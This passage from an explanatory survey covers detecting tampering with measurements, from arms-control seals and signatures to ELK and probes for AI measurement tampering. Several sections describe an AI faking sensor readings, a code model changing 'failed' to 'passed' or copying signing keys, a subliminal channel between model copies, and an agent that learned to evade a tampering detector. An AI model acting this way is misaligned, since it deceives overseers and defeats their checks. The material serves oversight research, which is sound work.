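A stronger signal exposes replayed data sooner but disturbs the machine more. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a system to keep the signal weak in normal operation and strengthen it when the readings look suspicious. On a physical motor, the detector identified a replay attack with certainty within five samples.

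Cameras are harder to check because nobody has a simple equation for how an image should change. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to predict the change from the robot's commands, including the secret signal. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm, and an attacker replaced its live video with an earlier recording. The detector caught the replay in 29 of 30 runs with the secret signal, after a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and in none without it. In a separate test of 30 replay attacks, the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 runs, but in none when the detector could trigger an emergency stop.

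The detector also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 normal runs. At these rates, if one run in a hundred were an attack, only about 5% of alarms would be real.

Watermarks work best against old recordings. *MoSign* (2026) authenticates virtual-reality users by their movements, using fresh random challenges. It rejected every replay that came from another session or was more than one short time window old. It isn't designed to stop an attacker who relays a genuine response as it happens.

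A watermark can also show that a signal is live without showing that V is true. Suppose the vault's owner makes the lamp flicker at random and checks that the picture flickers too. A recording from yesterday would fail this check, but a glass replica under the same lamp would pass. The signal would have to test a property that differs between diamond and glass, such as how quickly heat flows through them. These methods also assume that the controller can be trusted, even if the sensors can't. If the controller is the AI that the owner wants to check, somebody else has to generate the signal and keep it secret from the AI.

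### Does enough capability always win?

People may find it too difficult to tamper with every measurement at once, according to Roger and colleagues, but that says little about a much more capable agent. The claim that such an agent could always fake everything needs several premises:

- **Reach.** The sensors it can't touch must not be enough to determine V. If they are enough, intelligence alone doesn't help, because any lie about V will contradict them. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, with lasting control of the world, would meet this premise.
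- **Knowledge.** It has to know what the untouched sensors will show and what any secret signal contains. Nobody can guess the results of 20 coin tosses more than about once in a million tries, though a capable agent might steal the list.
- **Endurance.** It has to keep up the deception for as long as somebody might check.
- **Cost.** Faking the readings has to be a better deal than achieving the goal. Without this premise, the agent could fake everything but would have no reason to.

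Suppose the vault's guard earns 1 if all ten sensors show the diamond and 0 if they all show an empty vault. As before, the diamond stays safe 90% of the time if the guard patrols and 50% of the time if it spends its time faking sensor readings, so a guard that patrols earns 0.9 on average. The last column shows what happens if the guard loses 10 whenever the sensors disagree.

| How the guard fakes the readings | Chance of hiding a theft | Average reward, no penalty | Average reward, with penalty |
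|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, 90% chance each | 35% | 0.67 | −2.58 |
| One by one, 99% chance each | 90% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| One by one, 99.9% chance each | 99% | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Through a shared cable, 90% chance | 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The penalty makes patrolling the better choice for a guard with a 99% chance of faking each sensor, but not for one with a 99.9% chance. It doesn't affect the attack on the cable, because that attack never makes the sensors disagree. Greater capability could also favour honest work. If the guard could keep the diamond safe 99.9% of the time by patrolling, patrolling would be better than the option in every row of the table.

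A heavy penalty is practical only if the sensors are very reliable. If each gives a wrong reading 1% of the time, ten sensors will disagree about 10% of the time with no tampering. The penalty would then push an honest guard's average reward below zero.

The difficulty of faking also depends on how many other effects achieving the goal would have. Roger and colleagues mention an AI running a power plant that might hack the electricity meters instead of generating power. But the plant's customers would notice if their lights went out, so the AI would have to get electricity from somewhere else, which might be as hard as generating it. A diamond that stays in a vault has few effects beyond the sensor readings, so its absence is much easier to hide.

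## How do engineers and arms inspectors trust sensors held by another party?

A few sensors can be enough to expose a lie, as long as the party they monitor can't interfere with them. Arms inspectors have to prevent interference with instruments that run unattended for months on that party's own land. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, point out that the monitored state, or host, often insists on knowing exactly how the equipment works and may have world-class mathematicians to help it cheat.

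The host, in turn, worries that the instrument may be a spying device. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the United States regarded promises to disarm without adequate controls as empty, while the Soviet Union regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage. The inspecting side, or monitor, therefore needs assurance that the instrument's data are genuine, and the host needs assurance that the instrument sends nothing else. Here V is whether the host is keeping the treaty, M is the data that reach the monitor, and C includes the instrument and the line that carries its data.

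### A seismometer in a borehole

Underground nuclear explosions shake the ground, so each side in a test ban could place seismometers on the other's territory. In the late 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, built an unattended station for this purpose in less than 18 months, according to the laboratory's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*. In such designs, according to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, engineers would put the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone trying to reach the seismometers would probably shake them enough to leave a record.

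The data still had to cross the host's territory, where the host could replace the record of an explosion with that of a quiet day. Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's work on cryptography, spent years on this problem. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives an example of message authentication that works as follows:

1. The instrument takes a reading of 48 bits (binary digits) and adds 16 zeros to the end.
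2. It encrypts all 64 bits together with a secret key, so that every part of the result depends on every part of the input.
3. The monitor decrypts the result and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros.

A forger who doesn't know the key and sends 64 random bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. Without the encryption, a forger could cut the zeros off a genuine message and attach them to a false one.

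But the host also wants to read the messages, to check that they contain only seismic data. If the instrument and the monitor share one key, anyone who can use it to read messages can also forge them. The monitor could hand over each key after the message was sent, but the host would then be too late to stop any secret in it from getting out. Simmons solved this by using one key for encrypting and another for decrypting. The host can hold the decryption key from the start and read every message before forwarding it, but can't feasibly work out the encryption key.

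Modern digital signatures use a similar pair of keys and leave the data readable. The instrument computes a hash of the data, a short number that typically changes drastically if any of the data change. It then uses its private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data.

### Disputes about who signed

Authentication must also protect the host from false accusations. A monitor that shares a key with the instrument could invent evidence of a nuclear test. Even with two keys, Anderson explains, a party could disown a signed message by claiming that the official responsible for signing had defected and forged it. The designers therefore wanted the instrument to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held them.

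Whoever built the instrument may still have hidden something inside. Several proposals had one side build multiple identical devices and the other side dismantle a sample. If one of ten devices is rigged and the inspecting engineers dismantle nine at random, the rigged one has a 1 in 10 chance of being installed in the ground.

Simmons's later paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a complete scheme that chains together two or more authentication channels. Each party contributes one channel and has to trust only its own. Nobody can forge a message undetected unless all the parties cooperate, and none of the data have to be secret from anyone. But the paper assumes that a suitable instrument already exists and that cheating can happen only in the data the instrument produces.

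### Messages hidden in a signature

Letting the host read everything was not enough. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) writes that in 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Anderson explains that trucks would move 100 missiles at random among the silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor package in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign the one-bit answer, and send it to Moscow through a US facility.

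If the package could secretly send ten more bits, they could identify the silo, because ten bits can take 1,024 different values. Simmons discovered that the signature could carry them. In the simplest version, the package has two secret encryption keys instead of one. The two keys turn the same answer into different coded messages, but the host's key decrypts both messages to that answer. The host sees what it expected, while a receiver who knows both secret keys can tell which one the package used, and so learns one extra bit.

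Some signature schemes make this easier because each signature includes a random number. The package can try random numbers until the signature contains the ten bits that identify the silo, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The signature is still valid and looks like any other. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed that some schemes could carry as much hidden information as open information. One remedy is a scheme with no random number, so that the sender can't choose between signatures.

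The United States never used the plan. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that Simmons attributed this to cost rather than the flaw, and that the National Security Agency thought the flaw would be easy to prevent in practice. A reader quoted in the article doubts parts of Simmons's background story, including which missile was involved.

Sometimes the host needs to remove sensitive data as well as read them. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes a device called the Red Box, which would let the host review and redact data while the monitor stays confident that they are authentic.

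### Stations, cameras and seals today

The International Monitoring System, the network of stations that records signs of nuclear explosions, uses digital signatures. A 1996 Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication for a treaty with many members. If the members had shared a single key, any member that could check the data could also have forged them.

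Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the system protects data from its stations. Each station generates its keys inside a security token and signs its data in batches. The International Data Centre checks the signatures and excludes data that fail the check when it looks for explosions. The equipment stands in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that reports any intrusion. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background readings and compare its signals with those of other stations. Stations also authenticate incoming commands, because someone who could send a false calibration command might not need to forge any data. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* describes training that the treaty organisation gave station operators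 in April 2026, which covered generating key pairs and installing certificates.

Shared keys still have some uses. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin recommend shared-key codes for large volumes of routine data that inspectors send from tablets during a site visit, because these codes are faster. They recommend signatures for critical evidence, because signatures prevent an inspector from later denying having sent it.

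The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, monitors far more places. In an older count, the IAEA listed over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Nuclear Engineering International describes the traditional seal as a coin-sized piece of copper and brass that closes a loop of wire and can't be reused.

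The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that a newer seal is gradually replacing this one. Inspectors can check the new seal on the spot, so fewer seals need to go back to headquarters. A new electronic seal was in use at eight facilities in four countries, and laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a storage area, were in place at five facilities. Many instruments send their data to the agency remotely, and image-recognition software now helps inspectors review recordings from seven Canadian facilities. The software saves time, but it also becomes part of C.

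The IAEA's surveillance systems, unattended instruments and electronic seals were available more than 99.9% of the time. That figure is based on equipment failures as a share of uses and doesn't measure how often a host could tamper with the equipment unnoticed.

### How well do seals work?

Signatures depend on physical protection, because a host that gets hold of the private key can sign whatever it likes. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) therefore treats the ability to reveal tampering as a requirement of authentication, in equipment that may have to work through an inspector's three-month absence. There are several ways to protect a device:

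- A tamper-resistant device is hard to get into, like the steel tube set in concrete.
- A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone got in, like a wire seal. It works only if an inspector later looks at it and recognises the signs.
- A tamper-responding device acts during the break-in, usually by erasing its secrets. Anderson describes command devices for nuclear weapons that destroy their own codes. When tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived, engineers split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart.

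In published tests over 15 years, Johnston's team examined hundreds of seal designs, including passive and electronic ones used for nuclear safeguards. With low-tech tools, the team could quickly open and reseal a container without detection, whichever seal was used.

These results date from 2007, so they don't cover the IAEA's newest seals. They show what skilled testers can do but don't measure how often hosts have cheated. Johnston and colleagues say that practical countermeasures exist for most of the attacks. These usually require inspectors to install and examine seals differently and to train on the weaknesses of each design, and few security programmes were willing to spend the time and money.

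People can also fail to make a simple check. In 2007, the US Air Force flew six nuclear warheads to Louisiana by mistake, and they were missing for 36 hours. Anderson recounts how handlers, ground crew, a control centre and the navigator each had a chance to notice the error. Like sensors that share a cable, these checks weren't independent, because people check less carefully when they expect somebody else to catch mistakes.

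Johnston and colleagues prefer "anti-evidence" seals. An ordinary seal has to store a sign of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the host time to hide the sign or fit a counterfeit. An anti-evidence seal starts with a secret number, typically one or two bytes long, and erases it on detecting tampering. A counterfeit is then useless unless the host can guess the number, a 1 in 65,536 chance with two bytes. The seal still has to detect the tampering in time to erase the number.

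They also propose a way to protect old data when the device fails to detect a break-in. The instrument encodes each digit of a reading with a fresh random table, which assigns each of the ten digits a different digit as its code (occasionally the digit itself), then erases the table. Suppose it encodes 1663 as 2807. A host that breaks in later may know both numbers, but they reveal only one entry in each of the four tables. To change a digit of the reading, the host has to guess the right code from the nine that remain. The chance of changing all four digits successfully is 1 in 6,561. The method protects only readings from before the break-in. If the device doesn't notice the intruder and erase the information that fixes the order of its unused tables, the host can fake all later readings.

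### Before the lens

A monitoring camera produces its evidence in several steps:

scene → light → image sensor → digital record → signature → monitor

A valid signature shows only that the digital record hasn't changed since signing. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues explain in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that safeguards cameras sign their images close to the image sensor, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering. This leaves little opportunity to alter the data between the sensor and the signature. But if someone puts a photograph of the scene in front of the lens, the camera will sign the image of that photograph, and the signature will be valid.

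The same limit applies to cameras that sign pictures for photographers. Baldwin and colleagues cite a 2011 report that hackers had cracked Nikon's image verification system. Better cryptography can help prevent such attacks on the signing process, but it doesn't stop someone from pointing a working camera at a convincing print or screen and getting a signed picture.

Inspectors can reduce the risk by placing several cameras so that each appears in another's view. A clock in the scene is less useful, because its owner can set it to any time. Baldwin and colleagues suggest shining lights on the scene in a pattern the host can't predict, then checking that the pattern appears in the images. They built a test version with coloured LEDs and about two metres between the camera and the optics that faced the scene. A blue spot was clearly visible even in a bright room, but they hadn't yet automated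 the check. They didn't test it against a determined attacker. Like the flickering lamp in the diamond vault, the lights can't expose a replica.

Radiation detectors have a similar weakness, since someone could alter a detector before it produces any data to sign. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper on finding altered gamma-ray detectors by testing them against one another.

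### When the host is a software agent

Johnston and colleagues warn that conventional cryptography gives no significant security once an adversary gets inside the sending device. A code-writing model is already inside if it controls the computer that runs its tests, computes its reward and signs the result. It could copy the key, or change "failed" to "passed" just before the signature. Signing helps if a separate machine runs the tests and holds the key, because the model then can't alter the result undetected, even if the result passes back through the model's own computer.

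Developers have an advantage over arms inspectors, who must put their seismometers in the host's ground, because developers usually own all the machines and can choose which ones the model may use. Developers can also borrow practices from treaty verification, such as assuming that the adversary knows the whole design except the keys, refusing to use unsigned data, and authenticating commands to the measuring equipment. Erasing keys after use would protect records made before a break-in, whether the intruder is a person or a program.

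Even an authenticated measurement can miss what the inspector wants to know. A signed test report can prove that a program passed certain tests on a trusted machine, but the program may still fail on other inputs. A model that can choose the random numbers in its signatures could also use them as a subliminal channel, passing hidden messages to another copy of itself.

Other safeguards depend on the adversary's abilities being limited. Dismantling a sample of devices works only if the engineers can recognise a hidden function. Occasional inspections are enough only if the host can't do too much between visits, but software can copy itself or rewrite its records in seconds. Most cryptography relies on the belief that nobody can do certain calculations in a reasonable time, but Johnston and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes broken supposedly secure methods with surprising ease.

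One-time authentication codes avoid that last assumption. In Anderson's example, a commander and a subordinate secretly agree that every genuine order will be a number that leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An enemy who doesn't know the remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of forging an order, and greater intelligence or computing power doesn't improve those odds. But this code fails once the enemy sees a genuine order, because adding 337 to it gives another number that passes the check.

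Even perfect authentication doesn't give the monitor any power over the host. In February 2026, the IAEA stopped all its in-field verification in Iran (IAEA, 2026), and no seal or signature could replace that access. A seal deters tampering only if someone can act when it is broken, so seals would offer little protection against an agent that could already stop people from switching it off.

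## Can tampering be detected from what a model itself represents?

Seals and signatures can't show that someone has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. But a system that accurately predicts what the camera will show probably has to represent the photograph internally. If people could read that representation, they could catch tampering that no sensor reveals.

### Asking the predictor

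*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a vault whose security AI is built around a predictor. The predictor uses a camera's recent pictures and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People judge the predicted pictures, and the AI searches for plans whose predictions they will like. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the AI may choose one that covers the lens.

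The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People have to supply the correct answers for training, so they can use only cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would give the same answers in those cases:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it in human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator checks which points contain the diamond.
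- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the pictures and the plan.

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond sits in plain view | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber carries it out on camera | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it after the guard clumsily covers the lens | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it after tampering that nobody can follow | "No" | "Yes" |

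The two reporters differ only in the last case, which people can't label correctly, so they perform equally well in training if all the labels are correct. If people make even one mistake in the training labels, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it makes the same mistake.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways around this problem. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but found a possible counterexample to each main family of proposals. One proposal would penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world changes only slightly. If a robber raised a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until it went up between two frames, a human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe", while a direct translator would not. But a predictor might represent the world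 as a list of sentences, and adding "not" to one of them would be a small change inside the model but a large change in the world it describes.

ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples show only that a method could fail. For simple settings such as the grid with two cameras and a pressure plate, ARC saw very little reason to expect a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator.

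### A test with known answers

Roger and colleagues turned part of this problem into an experiment, which they call measurement tampering detection. Each example contains a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector never sees during training. The examples come in two sets:

- In the trusted set, every measurement matches the true answer. It represents simple cases that people understand well enough to rule out tampering.
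- In the untrusted set, some examples are fake positives, and the detector's designer doesn't know which.

The detector gives each example a score, which should be higher for real positives than for fake ones. The researchers judge it by

AUROC = P(a random real positive scores higher than a random fake positive)

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Here is a simplified fake positive in the style of the vault dataset, with only one of the three checks:

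```
vault = [Diamond()]
str = lambda x: "Diamond"        # the protector rewrites a check
vault.pop()                      # the robber takes the diamond
print("Diamond" in str(vault))   # prints True
```

Without the second line, the program would print "False". The language model receives the code but not the results, so it has to predict them.

The vault is one of four datasets:

| Dataset | Goal state | Measurements | How a fake positive arises |
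|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness and printed description | Code changes the checks or leaves decoys |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really earns its target profit | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and transaction records | The AI plans to deceive the auditor |
| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list | Whether a revised text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar revisions |
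| Function correctness | A function does what its description requires | Test results | A wrong function passes every test |

In the stories, GPT-4 supplies both the measurements and the "true" answers, so a much simpler detector might be to ask a capable model whether the AI earned the money. Roger and colleagues accept that this would work on at least some of their datasets. They doubt it would work where a model understands more than people do, because a model trained on human writing may answer with what people would think.

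The last dataset stretches the definition of tampering, because a program can pass the tests wrongly without anything altering the measuring channel. For example, a function that should add two numbers might instead double the first, and it would still pass if the tests only add 1 to 1 and 2 to 2.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the faked ones. In most of their methods, they then trained a probe on the model's internal activity, as Goodfire did to find false claims.

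To probe for evidence of tampering, the researchers train a probe to distinguish untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other from trusted examples, in which there was no tampering. In the vault dataset, 15% of the 20,000 untrusted examples have contradictory measurements, and there are 5,000 trusted examples. The researchers then apply the probe to untrusted examples whose measurements all look good, hoping that successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model. A related "dirtiness" probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.

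Probing after concept erasure removes information about whether the measurements look good, then trains a probe on what remains. Suppose the model's internal activity consists of two numbers, one for whether the measurements look good and one for whether the diamond is there. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0) and an undisguised theft is (0, 0). The two numbers always agree in the trusted set, so a probe trained there could rely on either.

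The method takes the average difference between untrusted examples with good measurements and those without. It scales this difference to length 1, which gives a direction n, and removes that direction from each example z:

z − (z · n)n

If a fraction f of the good-looking untrusted examples are fake, the average difference is (1, 1 − f). After the removal, the distance between a real positive and a theft is

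f / √(1 + (1 − f)²)

Thefts end up between the real and fake positives, so a probe that learns to separate real positives from thefts will also rank real positives above fakes. But the distance is only 0.16 when f = 0.2, as in the vault training data, compared with 0.78 when f = 0.8. When fakes are rare, the method also removes most of the useful information. This fits Roger and colleagues' finding that concept erasure beat the other probes only when fakes were common relative to real positives.

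Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model itself to predict each measurement on all the examples, and also to predict whether all the measurements will look good. The researchers train this overall prediction without the untrusted examples where all the measurements look good. They hope the model will then base the overall prediction on its representation of the diamond, and not learn to count tampering as another way to get good measurements.

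### How well the probes worked

On the vault dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. These methods and concept erasure all beat the two simple baselines, training only on the trusted set and using the measurement predictor's own confidence. The ceiling is a probe trained on the true answers, which could beat the score of 0.93 by at most 0.07. The paper is inconsistent about how close the methods come to this ceiling. According to its results section, none comes close, but according to its summary table, four nearly match it.

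The methods did worse on the other datasets. On the stories, all three kinds of probe beat the baselines but fell far short of the ceiling, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Some probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fakes above real positives. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering clearly beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling. On function correctness, no method significantly beat the simplest baselines.

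One possible reason is that the language models, which had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, had trouble predicting the measurements in the last two datasets. Their AUROC was 0.75–0.84 on those datasets, compared with over 0.9 for the vault and the stories. A model that can't predict the measurements well may not represent what causes them.

Some of Roger and colleagues' further experiments make the vault result less impressive as evidence that probes can read what a model represents about the diamond:

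- They replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, and the scores hardly changed. The models may have relied on patterns in the artificial data more than on an understanding of code.
- A simpler version of exclusion fine-tuning, which left out the good-looking untrusted examples altogether, scored 0.90. The explanation that motivated the method is therefore unlikely to be why it worked.
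- The test excluded cases where the diamond was safe but at least one check would have looked good without it. A guard that protects the diamond and fakes a sensor as a backup would fall into this group.

Probing for evidence of tampering also had a more basic weakness. It stopped working when the researchers added a statement to each story about whether the auditor would find such evidence, because the probe could learn "the auditor will notice something" instead of "somebody tampered". This is close to the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues feared. Training the whole model to detect contradictory measurements, instead of adding a probe to the measurement predictor, raised the scores of some versions of the method to 0.90–0.95.

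### From a ranking to a decision

An AUROC measures how well scores rank examples, but a developer also needs a threshold for rejecting them. In the vault dataset, Roger and colleagues tried to set, without using any true answers, a threshold that would let through 5% of fake positives. They fitted two bell curves to the scores, one for real positives and one for fake positives, and the resulting threshold let through 3.8% of the fakes.

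The threshold also rejects some real positives. If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that lets through 5% of the fakes will reject about 33% of the real positives. With the vault's training mix, the share of fakes among the accepted positives would fall from 20% to about 2%. That trade-off could be good for a developer filtering training data, since rewarding a fake is usually worse than discarding a good example, but it would be bad if every rejection shut down a power plant.

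This calculation may be too optimistic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal activity to find jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Several detectors with a high AUROC caught far fewer attacks at the chosen threshold than the bell-curve calculation suggests. For one model, the detection rate for one type of attack ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which examples the researchers happened to draw for the reference set, while the overall AUROC stayed fairly stable.

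### Why tampering might be easier to find than other secrets

Roger and colleagues expect tampering to be easier to detect than most other things a model might represent. They give two reasons but have doubts about both.

The first reason is that failed tampering can leave contradictory readings, and a failed honest plan rarely does. A predictor that models how a plan might fail could therefore represent contradictory readings as a possible result of tampering, even if it predicts that the tampering will succeed.

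Some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail, and the predictor may not represent how a plan could go wrong. An honest guard who stops a robber from hacking the cameras could also be mistaken for someone tampering, because the robber's hack could have produced contradictory readings too. Training examples may also run out, because the probe needs failed tampering attempts, which become rare as an agent gets better at tampering. To supply more examples, Roger and colleagues suggest that people could produce partial tampering themselves, or train a model to tamper in a safer environment.

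The second reason is that different things make the measurements agree in real and fake positives. If the diamond is there, that one fact explains its shine, its hardness and its description, but if it's gone, something else has to make the three checks agree.

The researchers imagine a robot, Rob, that understands only how the predictor works on trusted examples. Rob follows the predictor's calculation for the first measurement, then guesses the other measurements. If the first is a real positive, Rob recognises the step that represents the diamond and expects the others to look good too, but if it is a fake positive, Rob doesn't recognise the calculation and can't say what the others will show.

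This works only if the predictor represents the diamond once and uses that representation for every measurement. It might instead predict each measurement separately. For example, a model could predict each software test's result by looking for mistakes in the lines the test runs, without representing whether the whole function is correct. The predictor might also use entirely different calculations for complicated cases than for simple ones. Roger and colleagues aren't sure that either idea is fully coherent, and they call their optimism "quite speculative".

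If detection did work, an owner could check a plan and reject it before the guard carries it out, because none of their methods needs the plan's actual measurements. This would help most with actions that do irreversible damage.

However, these tests used examples fixed in advance, and no agent gained anything by fooling a probe. The apple-collecting agent, by contrast, trained against a tampering detector and learned to evade it. Roger and colleagues recommend testing their own methods in a similar way, with agents that earn more reward if the detector doesn't flag them.

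### Looking for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection generalises the second idea. In ARC's version, researchers would first explain why a model predicts that the screen will show a diamond in trusted cases, perhaps because light reflects off an object that stays in place. For a new case, they would check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. Even an atom-by-atom replica swapped in for the diamond would fail the check, because the object on the plinth would not have stayed in place.

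This needs a precise account of what counts as an explanation, which ARC didn't have. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* treats measurement tampering as a central example, but notes that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition. A detector might also raise a false alarm when an honest guard protects the diamond in an unusual way. If a robber tunnels in for the first time and the guard fills the tunnel with foam, the diamond is safe, but nothing similar happened in the trusted set.

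Researchers have mostly tested the idea on models with a known oddity. EleutherAI, a research group, trained "quirky" models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". Its *mad research update* reported that a simple method detected the unreliable rule with an average AUROC of 0.95. Its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that newer methods, which estimated how parts of the model affected its answer, did not consistently beat methods that used only its internal activity.

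The good result didn't carry over well. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found much worse detection on non-arithmetic tasks after the researchers switched from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, and called the results discouraging. The names had also made the original test too easy, because a detector could do well just by flagging prompts that didn't contain "Alice". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 of each type and tested on names the detectors hadn't seen. Detection became harder on nearly every task.

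Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors, and none worked across all models and tasks. On Llama, average scores on the non-arithmetic tasks were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. The detectors also tended to fail on the same tasks, so combining them might add little. They think such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but not yet when they are high. Their quirky models used faulty rules of thumb rather than deliberate deception.

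### Backdoors and larger models

A newer method avoids reading internal activity, which an adversary can disguise. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They record how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of error, on trusted examples and on the case under examination. For the latter, they measure the loss against the model's own answer, since they don't know the correct one. In its basic form, the score is

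average over trusted examples i of corr(lossᵢ, loss on the new case)

If the losses rise and fall together, the model probably relies on the same mechanism in both. A low correlation suggests a different one.

The researchers tested the method on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It scored at least 0.98 for several types in language models, including models trained to disguise their internal activity. These results are much stronger than EleutherAI's, but backdoors may be easier to detect. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to rely on weights that barely affect normal behaviour, or ordinary tests would expose it. Nothing similar requires a predictor's representation of a covered lens to be separate from its other representations of cameras.

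Some backdoors may not use a separate mechanism either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models that acquired harmless triggers during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. It warns that if such triggers work through a model's normal mechanisms, detectors that look for unusual internal activity could miss them.

Another difficulty with larger models is that a probe may score well by picking up on the wording of a text. *PARALLAX* (2026) proposes checks for this and applies them to detectors of false statements in Llama-3.3-70B, which is 200 times the size of the model in the vault experiment. Whenever a detector's AUROC is above 0.85, the paper compares it with a baseline that sees only the text. If the difference is below 0.05, the detector may add nothing to what the wording already reveals. The same comparison would be useful for the vault dataset,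 where scrambling the code hardly affected the scores.

Researchers have made little use of Roger and colleagues' datasets since 2023. Johnston and colleagues discuss the datasets but test on quirky models, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues test on backdoors and other unusual inputs. A score of 0.98 on backdoors therefore can't be compared with 0.93 on the vault, and it is unclear whether the newer method would detect a faked measurement.
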